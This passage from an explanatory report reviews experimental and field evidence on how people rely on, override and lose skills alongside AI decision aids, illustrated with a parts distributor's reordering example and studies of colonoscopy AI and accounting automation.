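When a distributor keeps its buyers involved, the results still depend on how they treat the AI's proposals. Their approval adds little if they keep accepting its orders after it has started to fail, and if they reject good orders, the firm is paying for a system that nobody follows. Researchers have run laboratory experiments on how people use decision aids since the late 1970s, but few of these experiments changed the conditions partway through, so much of the evidence about drift is indirect.

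### Whether decision aids help at all

*Decision Support System Effectiveness* (Sharda, Barr and McDonnell, 1988) reported that most claims for decision support systems (DSSs) rested on anecdotes and case studies, and that the few laboratory experiments had conflicting results. *How and Why Decision Models Influence Marketing Resource Allocations* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues, 2001) tallied the results of the eleven studies in that review. People decided better with a DSS in six studies and worse in one, and it made no difference in the other four.

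Sharda, Barr and McDonnell's own experiment used a business game in two sections of a strategy course. Students played in teams of three for eight weeks, and only the teams in one section had a decision support system (DSS). Those teams made significantly more effective decisions overall. They took longer to decide at first, but the difference disappeared after the third week, so a one-day experiment would have overestimated how much the DSS slowed decisions. The teams with a DSS also reported looking at more alternatives and feeling more confident, although neither difference was statistically significant.

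All the teams with a DSS were in the same class, so some other difference between the two classes might explain part of the result. The experiment compared teams with and without an aid, so it can't show what the teams would have done if the aid had begun to give bad advice.

Lilien and colleagues made a more realistic comparison, in which all participants had the same data and a spreadsheet, and some also had a decision support system (DSS) built on a model of the market. The tasks came from two companies, ABB Electric and Syntex Labs, which had to decide how to divide their sales effort and which customers to target. The researchers knew how the market had responded. People with the DSS moved further from starting points such as the previous plan, and their decisions were likely to earn more.

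However, DSS users often did not report better results. Expert judges, who stood in for managers, often couldn't tell good decisions from poorer ones. If people don't notice when an aid helps them, they will probably be slow to notice when it stops helping.

*An experimental validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton framework* (1989) tested a different part of the early theory on MBA students. Gorry and Scott Morton had argued that different kinds of decision need different kinds of information. For example, a clerk reordering stock needs detailed, current figures, while a board planning a merger can use broader, older ones. The experiment firmly supported the idea that information needs vary with the type of system in the predicted direction. How well students could distinguish the attributes of information depended partly on how the researchers presented it, and also on field dependence,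 which is how strongly an item's surroundings affect a person's perception of it.

This supports the framework as a description of what information people need. It isn't evidence about whether structured decisions are safer to delegate, or about how a decision loses its structure.

### Forecasting from a similar case

Hoch and Schkade (1996), in *A Psychological Approach to Decision Support Systems*, studied how people forecast and then designed a decision aid to address their weaknesses. They found that people often search their experience for a similar situation and make small adjustments to it. Their theoretical model predicted, and an experiment confirmed, that this strategy would do reasonably well in a highly predictable environment and quite poorly in a less predictable one.

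A simplified calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose the distributor's buyer has to forecast how many seals a promotion will sell, and sales vary between promotions with a standard deviation of 100 seals. The buyer can see some of the causes, such as the size of the discount and the season, and the rest is luck. If R² is the share of the variance that the visible causes explain, the typical errors are:

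copying a matching case: 100 × √(2(1 − R²))

using a linear model: 100 × √(1 − R²)

The extra 2 appears because copying a past promotion also copies its random variation, which is unrelated to that of the next promotion. A linear model estimated from many promotions averages out most of this variation.

| Forecasting method | Typical error if R² is 0.9 | Typical error if R² is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
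| Copy the matching case | 45 seals | 118 seals |
| Use the linear model | 32 seals | 84 seals |
| Always forecast the average | 100 seals | 100 seals |

In the less predictable environment, copying the matching promotion is worse than ignoring the discount and the season. Small adjustments don't solve the problem, because if the matching promotion sold 100 seals more than usual, the best forecast from that case alone is only 30 more than usual. These figures assume a perfect match and a linear relationship that the model has estimated well, so real differences could be smaller.

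As a remedy, Hoch and Schkade gave people a simple linear model together with a computerised database of past cases. This significantly improved people's forecasts, and Hoch and Schkade suggested using the combination to forecast promotions in grocery shops.

Low predictability differs from change over time. In a stable but noisy market, the discount and the season might explain 30% of the variance every year for decades. A linear model suits that market because old cases are as informative as new ones. In a changing market, the visible causes might explain 90% of the variance until a competitor opens nearby. After that, the old cases are an unreliable guide for both the model and anyone searching the database.

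Averaging can be a disadvantage when conditions change. If the supplier's delivery time jumps from five days to ten, a buyer who copies the latest delivery has the right figure for the next order. After the first ten-day delivery, a forecast that averages the last 20 deliveries would be 5.25 days. Hoch and Schkade's result is therefore a good reason to give people a model in noisy conditions, but it is not evidence that the model protects them against drift.

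### Reliance without feedback

After drift, people should rely less on a system in cases where it has become worse than they are. *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) examined whether they do so under covariate shift. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) describes that study's result as surprising: people relied on the model more for cases unlike its training data, where it performed worse.

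One possible reason is that people also feel less sure of themselves on unfamiliar cases, and so defer to the model when it is least dependable. If so, having a person approve an AI's decisions would protect less against covariate shift than managers might expect.

People may also judge a model by the wrong evidence. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each case, a participant read 22 facts, made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer.

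The first experiment had 301 participants, who never learned whether they or the model were right. They began with 20 cases on which most people feel confident. Lu and Yin set the model to agree with the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but kept it right 70% of the time in all three versions. The last ten cases were ones people find hard, and every version gave the same advice on them.

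Participants who had seen more agreement relied more on the model in those last ten cases. Those who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer more often than those who had seen the least, by about half a standard deviation. This held whether the advice was right or wrong.

Agreement between a person and a model is a poor guide to accuracy if both make the same mistake, which seems likely after concept drift. A buyer with twenty years' experience and a model trained on data from the same period would both expect a supplier to deliver in five days, even after its delivery times had changed. Their agreement would reassure the buyer even though both were wrong.

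In the second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 new participants the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 cases. Participants who were told 80% then relied on the model more, and there was no longer clear evidence that earlier agreement, a misleading cue, increased reliance.

But all the versions gave the same advice in the last ten cases, so a better earlier record did not mean better advice in those cases. A firm could create the same problem by showing its buyers last year's accuracy figure. If the AI has become less accurate since then, the figure would encourage buyers to keep trusting it. Firms should probably state the dates and kinds of orders that an accuracy figure covers.

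The third experiment had 402 participants and varied how confident people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Lu and Yin analysed the 308 whose overall agreement with it was comparable. When people had agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, they relied on it less if they also felt sure when they disagreed with it than if they felt doubtful. When they had agreed with it on doubtful cases, their confidence during disagreements made no significant difference. Lu and Yin suggest that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they are sure of. A new buyer might react the same way, although Lu and Yin warn against generalising from laypeople on one task to experts in high-stakes work.

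### Unusual cases among ordinary ones

Covariate shift often starts with a few unfamiliar cases among many ordinary ones, and people seem to handle this mixture badly. In an online experiment, DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues (2024, *Warnings and Endorsements*) had participants adjust an AI's predictions. An AI may do well on cases that resemble its training data and badly on outliers, so people should usually adjust its predictions more for outliers. Participants' adjustments for the two kinds of case were too similar. Those who saw both kinds ended up 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those who saw only one kind.

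Suppose the distributor's AI forecast is two seals too low for a standard customer and 20 too low for a building contractor. A buyer who adds ten to every forecast orders eight too many for the standard customer and ten too few for the contractor. A buyer who handled only one type of customer could learn the right correction much more easily.

In a second experiment, DiSorbo and colleagues added a warning to outliers, an endorsement to ordinary cases, or both. Warnings reduced the average distance from the best prediction by 35%, endorsements by 28%, and both together by 49%. If the 49% reduction applied to the first experiment, participants who saw a mixture of cases would still be roughly 25% to 40% further from the best prediction than those who saw only one type. A third experiment found that the messages also worked when some cases lay just outside the range of the training data.

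This simple change to the software produces large gains, but they depend on the software detecting unusual cases. After the flood, for example, it would probably endorse the usual order for 80 seals, which could discourage the buyer from questioning the order.

People can also decide in advance which types of case to delegate, which Lai and colleagues call conditional delegation. They tested it with 240 Mechanical Turk workers and a model that detected toxic comments on social media. Participants looked for keywords that marked comments on which the model seemed trustworthy, and the model could then act only on comments that contained those keywords. This is one of the few experiments in which people set something like a delegation boundary themselves.

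The main measure was the model's precision in flagging toxic comments. The rules raised precision both for a model trained on comments from the same community and for one trained on comments from elsewhere. With the same-community model, conditional delegation did better than the model alone or keyword rules without a model. With the other model, it did better than the model alone but worse than the keyword rules.

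Even laypeople could draw a boundary that limited the damage from a poorly matched model, but in that case the simpler fallback would have been better still. They could also watch how the model behaved on the comments it would have to handle, which an organisation might not be able to do. The experiment doesn't show whether people would redraw a boundary months later. Lai and colleagues did once withdraw a version of their model from a Reddit community, at the moderators' request, because it flagged too many harmless comments.

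A mismatch between a system and its cases can affect people's judgment as well. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 people in the UK to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each person saw 60 cases with an AI trained on equal numbers of each disease, and 60 with an AI trained mostly on dengue. The second AI resembles a tool that a clinic trained during an outbreak and kept using afterwards. The researchers chose cases so that both AIs were right half the time and differed only in their pattern of mistakes.

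When participants were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time on average with the balanced AI, but only 12% with the dengue-heavy one. Von Felten and colleagues think people detected the bias and then ignored good advice along with bad. Yet as the session went on, the same people became more likely to choose dengue before they saw the AI's advice, which suggests that people can pick up a system's mistakes even when they distrust it.

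The researchers registered their plan before adding the analysis of changes over the session, so that analysis is weaker evidence than the main result. An AI that is wrong half the time is also much worse than most systems firms would use. But if the effect occurs at lower error rates, a buyer who sees the AI's order every day is not a fully independent check on it.

### Experts, novices and uncertain conditions

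Experience might help people judge when to keep a decision for themselves. In *Experts, Novices, and AI*, Zhao and Gao (2025) tested this with an investment task in which participants could delegate to an AI under low or high uncertainty. Novices gained more from delegation when uncertainty was low, but when it was high, they lost more and experts did better.

Zhao's dissertation, *Role of Human Expertise in Influencing Human-AI Delegation and Task Performance*, reports the same pattern among 162 participants and attributes it to experts being less willing than novices to delegate. This reluctance harmed their results in calm conditions, where the AI had an advantage, and helped them in uncertain conditions, where that advantage was smaller.

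A general reluctance to delegate is enough to explain the experts' results. That reluctance is right in some conditions and wrong in others, even if the experts never notice a change, so the results don't establish that experts know when to take a decision back. The experiment also compared different people, so it can't show whether an expert who had been delegating happily would stop when uncertainty rose. A firm that put its most experienced buyers in charge of deciding what to delegate might be well protected against shocks but get worse results in ordinary months.

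Other experiments suggest that people abandon algorithms too readily after seeing them fail. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster when both make the same mistake. People sometimes preferred the human even after seeing the algorithm perform better.

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) offer an explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, based on nine studies with 4,820 participants. They found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning the first few units of error bother them more than later ones. This makes a risky forecaster attractive, because an occasional perfect forecast feels worth several very bad ones.

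For example, suppose a manager's dissatisfaction is the square root of the forecast error. A formula always misses by 16 seals, so the manager's dissatisfaction is 4. A buyer is right half the time and misses by 36 seals the other half, so the manager's average dissatisfaction is 3. The manager therefore prefers the buyer, even though the buyer's average miss of 18 seals is larger than the formula's. In a steadier market, the formula might always miss by one seal, while the buyer misses by zero or nine equally often. The manager's average dissatisfaction is then 1 with the formula and 1.5 with the buyer, so the manager prefers the formula.

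People may also judge an algorithm by the wrong standard. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a study in which participants chose human forecasts after learning that the algorithm usually missed their performance goal, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst thinks people ask whether an algorithm meets a target when they should ask whether it beats the human alternative.

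This mistake matters most after a shock that makes the decision harder for both people and the AI. In the earlier reordering example, the AI was still the cheaper choice after a shock that led both it and the buyers to make more errors, but a manager who had promised to keep errors below 10% might withdraw it anyway.

Chiang and Yin's participants relied too much on a failing model, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rejected a good one. The results may be compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Perhaps people rely on a drifting system for too long while its errors are hidden, then reject it too completely once they see them. None of these experiments followed the same people through both stages, so this is a guess. Still, the possibility gives an organisation a reason to set its thresholds for withdrawing and restoring a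 system in advance, when nobody is reacting to a recent failure.

### People and AI together

Many organisations respond to uncertainty by having a person and an AI decide together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

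The average covers both gains and losses. When people outperformed the AI, combining the two improved on what people achieved alone, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, studied predictions about reoffending and about people's professions. According to Lai and colleagues, the study concluded that a team is more likely to outperform both the person and the AI on cases unlike the training data, because the AI loses its advantage there.

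If the same pattern holds over time, drift that worsens only the AI's performance would make human involvement more valuable. The meta-analysis doesn't test this, because it compares experiments on different tasks. The tasks on which people beat an AI may differ in other ways from a task on which the AI has recently got worse.

The benchmark is also one that no firm could reliably meet in practice, because it requires knowing in advance whether the person or the AI will do better. Suppose the distributor's AI errs 4% of the time in normal months and 15% in disrupted ones, and buyers err 8% of the time in both. Suppose also that a buyer with the AI's advice errs 6% of the time in normal months and 9% in disrupted ones. The combination is never the best choice in any month. But if half the months are disrupted and nobody can tell which, it errs 7.5% of the time on average, against 8% for buyers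 alone and 9.5% for the AI alone. (This ignores the cost of the buyers' time.)

Models have improved considerably since most of the experiments in that review. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear. AI agents find and screen the papers and extract the results under a preregistered protocol. As of October 2026, among experiments that also tested the AI alone, combinations of people and AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. This interval overlaps heavily with the earlier one, so it isn't good evidence that the disadvantage has grown, but it suggests that adding newer studies hasn't eliminated it.

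A recent classroom inventory game by Baek and colleagues is an exception to the average result. People who set orders with a language model's advice earned more than the model did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' split would explain this if people were better than the model at that game.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied fact-checking and found that people underreacted to confident AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. The best policy they found was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases.

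This supports dividing cases between people and AI instead of having both work on every case. But the division depends on the AI's confidence, which concept drift can make unreliable. If the AI is confident but wrong about a new kind of claim, the people who might have caught the mistake wouldn't see the claim. Having people check a random sample of the cases the AI is confident about would reduce this risk.

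The best way to combine human and AI forecasts can also change with the subject. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted formulas that weighted the two on some topics, then tested each formula on a topic it had left out. Some formulas carried over without loss, and on questions about prices, the formula fitted to other topics did better than one fitted to prices. But the paper concludes that the relationship between human and AI forecasts can vary in ways that are hard to anticipate. Although the tests covered changes in topic rather than changes over time, a firm that last year tuned how much weight to give its buyers and its AI would have reason to check those weights after a shock.

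None of these newer studies repeats Chiang and Yin's experiment with a current language model. Such a model can generate an explanation of why a case looks unusual, which might help people notice a change, but it can also generate a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. The older experiments used simple predictions with little or no explanation, so repeating them with a language model could produce better or worse results.

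### Short tasks and lasting delegation

Most of these experiments are short. Lu and Yin's participants made up to 30 predictions, which is a little over an hour of work for a distributor that makes 1,000 decisions in a 40-hour week. Sharda, Barr and McDonnell's game lasted eight weeks, but a firm may delegate a decision for years before anything important changes. Participants in an hour-long experiment don't have time to become bored with checking orders that are nearly always right.

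The tasks also make people pay attention. Lu and Yin and von Felten and colleagues had participants give their own answer before seeing the model's, which researchers need to measure how far advice changes people's minds. But a buyer who approves 200 orders in a morning may not form an independent view of any of them, so the experiments may underestimate how long people would take to notice drift in a delegated decision.

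Incentives also differ between experiments and workplaces. Lu and Yin paid participants $1.50 for taking part in their first experiment, plus $1 if one randomly chosen answer was correct, so participants risked very little by following or ignoring the model. A manager who withdraws an AI system has to find staff, explain the cost and perhaps admit that buying the system was a mistake. Managers might therefore be slower than participants to stop using a model, or quicker if they expect blame for its next error. Company records are better evidence of how managers override models.

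*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites recent reviews that found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that experimenters usually measure accuracy and trust immediately after people use an AI. It argues that even longer studies mostly examine whether people rely on the AI appropriately, not whether they keep their ability to reason without it. People who lose that ability will struggle to take over if the AI stops working well, even if they relied on it appropriately before then.

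*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that their trust in AI became more selective, with people accepting it for some purposes and holding back for others. A first session may therefore be unrepresentative, but a change in what people say about AI in general doesn't show how they would react if one system got worse.

Short experiments have the important advantage that researchers can assign conditions at random. Lu and Yin could keep a model's accuracy fixed and change only how often it agreed with people, which they could not have done using a firm's records. Their evidence that agreement itself increases reliance is therefore fairly strong for that task. Students and online workers are also reasonable subjects for testing whether such a tendency exists, provided nobody uses the size of the effect to predict what a purchasing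 department will do.

A better test of lasting delegation would run for months and let participants hand a decision to an AI, take it back at a penalty, and learn the outcomes after a delay. Partway through, the researchers would change the conditions unannounced. The change would worsen only the AI's decisions for some participants, and make the decision harder for both the AI and the person for others. The researchers could then see who noticed, how long it took, and whether people in the second group stopped using the AI when it was still the better choice. Participants would probably watch more closely than real managers, because people in an experiment expect something to happen.

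## What happens when the aid is taken away

In the reordering example so far, buyers err 8% of the time whenever they get the task back. Suppose they instead err 12% of the time after two years without placing an order. A buyer's decision then costs 6 + 0.12 × 200 = $30, against $31 for the failing AI. Taking the task back saves $1,000 a week instead of $9,000, so the firm needs 36 weeks instead of four to recover the $36,000 it spends switching to the buyers and back. If the buyers err more than 12.5% of the time, the firm does better to leave the failing AI in charge.

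Buyers would presumably improve with practice. If their extra errors halved every four weeks, the firm would recover its switching costs in the ninth week. This would still take about twice as long as it would with buyers who had stayed in practice, and many shocks will be over by then.

### Development or reliance

A decision aid may improve decisions because its users understand the problem better, which researchers call development, or because they lean on the aid, which researchers call reliance. An experiment that only introduces an aid can't separate the two, because decisions improve either way. Barr and Sharda (1997), in *Effectiveness of decision support systems*, therefore introduced a decision support system to some decision makers and removed it from others. The aid improved decisions, but the gain may have come from reliance rather than better understanding.

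Removing an aid shows whether its benefit lasts, but a poor result afterwards doesn't prove that anyone lost a skill. A buyer who has forgotten how to forecast demand will do as badly as one who never learned. The difference matters to a firm because the buyer who forgot may recover quickly, while the other would have to learn the skill from scratch. After ten years of automated ordering, most of a purchasing department could be people who never learned to forecast.

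People can learn from some aids. *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations* tested a decision support system (DSS) that told users how much better they could do and how to correct their decisions. With both kinds of feedback, users' understanding of the problem moved closer to the system's model. Either kind alone had little effect. What users learned should help them if the software breaks down, but perhaps not after concept drift, because the model they learned would be out of date.

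In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainee surgeons practised stitching with a robot while an AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They did better than a control group when tested without the guidance. But the trainees made every stitch themselves, so they got practice that a buyer whose orders go out automatically does not get.

### Removing a language model

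*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants solved fraction problems or answered questions about short texts, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar that could give them the answer. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

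| Task | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that filter by copying answers. The second experiment used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank to six percentage points.

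In that experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so their choice may not have caused the difference. Some of the overall loss came from people giving up. In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group. However, nobody's pay depended on getting answers right, and a buyer can't skip an order as easily as participants could skip a problem.

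Liu and colleagues tested participants immediately after they had used the AI for only 10 to 15 minutes. The results are good evidence that AI can displace practice, but weak evidence about what experienced staff forget over several years. Other results are mixed. In a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues, cited in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), AI helped people while they had it, but the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor any learning afterwards.

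A small change to an AI tool may help people perform better once it is taken away. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran a fractions experiment with 704 people, most of whom used an AI that gave full answers only on request. Between problems, some participants saw a message about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their skills. The message roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer (an odds ratio of 0.47) and raised the odds of success on a later unaided test by about half (1.51). For someone who would otherwise get 70% right, that would mean about 78%.

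Maier and colleagues also offered ten points for a correct answer reached without substantial help and one point for a correct answer copied from the AI, but found no evidence that this changed anything. Reminders are therefore more promising than rewards, at least for people who decide case by case how much to hand over, though reminders would not help a buyer who never sees the orders.

### Endoscopists without their AI

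Some evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, which doctors use to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and switched it on for some dates and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided procedures in the three months before the AI arrived with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

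The doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure barely changed, so the doctors seem mostly to have found fewer of the less dangerous growths.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, so both the patients and the pace of work may have been different. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they can't say whether the doctors hurried. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could be partly regression to the mean.

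Another result makes it harder to blame lost skill alone. After the AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the AI helps at all, either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find or the doctors had become less careful even when using it.

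Three months also seems a short time for people with decades of experience to forget a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, they might need to pay closer attention more than they need retraining, and they could recover quickly. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". They say that doctors practise less of what the AI does reliably and turn to other parts of the job, and that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. In reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

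A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 matched procedures from three years at a single centre where half the rooms had AI. In procedures without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

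*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the procedures without AI. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Since the centre did not assign patients at random, the two groups may have differed in ways that the matching missed. But if the letter is right, a department could keep its detection rate steady while getting worse at finding the growths that matter most.

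Newer work hasn't settled the question. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on clinicians' skills after exposure to AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received an AI device and fell slightly at the others. That increase was measured while doctors still had the device, and an accompanying editorial warned that the device could hide trainees' weaknesses until someone removed it.

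The six-point drop in Poland could be real, but a firm shouldn't use it as an estimate of what its own staff will lose. In both the Polish study and Okumura and colleagues', about half of the procedures were done without AI, so neither can show what happens to people who stop doing a task altogether, which is the distributor's situation.

### When automation fails suddenly

Researchers on automation in fields such as aviation have studied a more abrupt withdrawal, in which the system fails and a person has to take over at once. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments comparing lower and higher degrees of automation. More automation correlated with better performance while the system worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse manual performance after it failed (−0.34, from nine experiments).

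The trade-off was sharpest between systems that only analysed information and systems that also chose or carried out an action. The correlations for that comparison were 0.68 and −0.90, but only six experiments made it, and not all of them tested manual performance. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should stay involved in choosing actions if a failed takeover would be serious. By that logic, a buyer who sees the AI's demand forecast and sets the quantity would be better able to take over than one who approves a finished order. However, the distributor would have to pay for that buyer's time on every order, which would remove most of the saving from automation.

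Most of these experiments used students, and the meta-analysis ranked their results without measuring how large the differences were. The failures also came soon after participants had last done the task by hand, so the experiments mainly show what happens when people lose track of what is going on. A buyer who returns after two years would have lost track and would also be out of practice. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the meta-analysis's selection criteria reasonable but doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces.

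### A company that dropped its software

Organisations also withdraw systems that work. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT services company that had used specialised software for fixed-asset accounting for more than a decade. The software calculated how much value the company's equipment and other long-term assets lost each year. In 2015 managers replaced it with a general accounting system that didn't automate this work, so the accountants had to do the calculations by hand, typically in a spreadsheet.

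After the software was withdrawn, the accountants had lost some of their expertise and had to relearn complicated procedures. They thought mistakes were likely, which is serious because the law can hold an accountant responsible for a wrong tax report. The researchers interviewed 16 people, but few of them worked on fixed assets, and nobody had measured the accountants' skills before the software arrived. The case shows that a planned withdrawal can cause these problems, but not how often it does.

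*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later study of an accounting firm, argues that neither workers nor managers may notice the loss of skill while the software is running. Reliance makes people complacent, so they pay less attention to what the software does, check its output less and let their own knowledge lapse, which makes them more reliant. If that is right, the distributor has to test whether its buyers could take over, rather than ask them.

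### Keeping a fallback alive

The simplest test is to keep sending some real orders to buyers. In normal conditions, a buyer's decision costs $13 more than the AI's, so rotating 50 of the 1,000 weekly orders to buyers costs $650 a week, or about $34,000 a year. After three months, the firm would have results from 650 orders, enough to estimate the buyers' error rate to within about one percentage point and distinguish 8% from 12%. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately.

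It is less clear whether rotation preserves skill. Both colonoscopy studies involved a form of rotation, and unaided detection fell in one but did not fall in the other. Fifty orders a week may also be too few to maintain skill. If a buyer can handle 250 orders a week, the firm would need four buyers to handle every order without the aid, and each would have been practising on about a dozen a week.

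Drills are cheaper because a practice order costs $6 of a buyer's time and is never sent, so mistakes cost nothing. Fifty a week come to about $16,000 a year. Drills can also cover rare events, such as a supplier going out of business. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or simulation, but don't test it. People may take less care when nothing is at stake.

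Unlike buyers' skills, a simpler reference model such as the EOQ formula doesn't decline with disuse. If it costs $1 an order to run and errs 12% of the time after the shock, each decision costs $25, less than with either the failing AI or the out-of-practice buyers. In Lai and colleagues' experiment on toxic comments, keyword rules also did better than a poorly matched model. But someone has to keep the formula's delivery times and costs up to date, and the formula is still no use in a flood.

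The firm can also reduce how much it needs from its fallback by taking back only the cases on which the AI is failing. In the earlier example, 110 of the AI's 150 weekly mistakes after the shock were on the 200 orders from building contractors. These are the weekly costs:

| Who decides after the shock | Buyers err 8% | Buyers err 12% |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | $31,000 | $31,000 |
| Buyers decide everything | $22,000 | $30,000 |
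| Buyers decide contractors' orders only | $13,200 | $14,800 |

Buyers' loss of practice removes almost all of the case for withdrawing the AI completely, but it hardly weakens the case for withdrawing it only from contractors' orders. The AI gets 55% of those orders wrong, so even a poor buyer would do much better, and one buyer could handle all 200. Partial withdrawal would not have this advantage if the AI's mistakes were spread evenly across all orders.

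### Skills that may not be worth keeping

All this practice costs money, and some skills are no longer useful. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) accept that people must let obsolete skills go to benefit from technology, and that maintaining them can hinder learning more useful ones. Few drivers of automatic cars need to practise changing gear. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the manager in the Finnish case still considered the automation highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught the team off guard.

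The distributor's figures partly support this argument. Suppose a ten-week shock comes once every five years, and rusty buyers recover at the rate assumed earlier. Keeping buyers in full practice would then save about $41,000 per shock, or roughly $8,000 a year, which is less than the cost of either rotation or drills. With partial withdrawal, the saving would be only a fifth of that. The firm might still rotate some orders to help it notice when the task has changed, but it would struggle to justify the rotation as training.

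A hospital could reach the opposite answer with the same calculation, because a missed cancer does far more harm than a late delivery of pump seals. People also need to keep a skill if they remain legally responsible for the result, as the Finnish accountants did.

The calculation covers only routine ordering, the skill that the AI and the formula can most easily replace. Handling the flood takes wider knowledge of suppliers, parts and customers. Buyers used to learn much of this while placing routine orders, so they may lose it along with the routine skill unless the firm works to preserve it. Practicing how to ration the last 20 seals would probably be more useful to buyers than placing another 50 practice orders for 80 seals.

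## Company records of people overriding models

A distributor that pays to keep its buyers in practice assumes that they can improve on the AI's decisions. They do this by overriding the system, which means replacing its decision or recommendation in a particular case. Many companies record what the model recommended, what the person chose and what happened afterwards. Most of these records concern demand forecasts, stock and prices.

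### The broken leg

In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl gave what became the standard example of a good reason to override a model. An equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The equation has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare, so anyone who knows about this one should ignore the prediction.

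A model's main advantage is consistency, while a person's is the ability to use a fact that nobody planned for. But people can mistake ordinary cases for exceptions, and Meehl and two colleagues later warned that professionals who are free to make exceptions seem to make too many.

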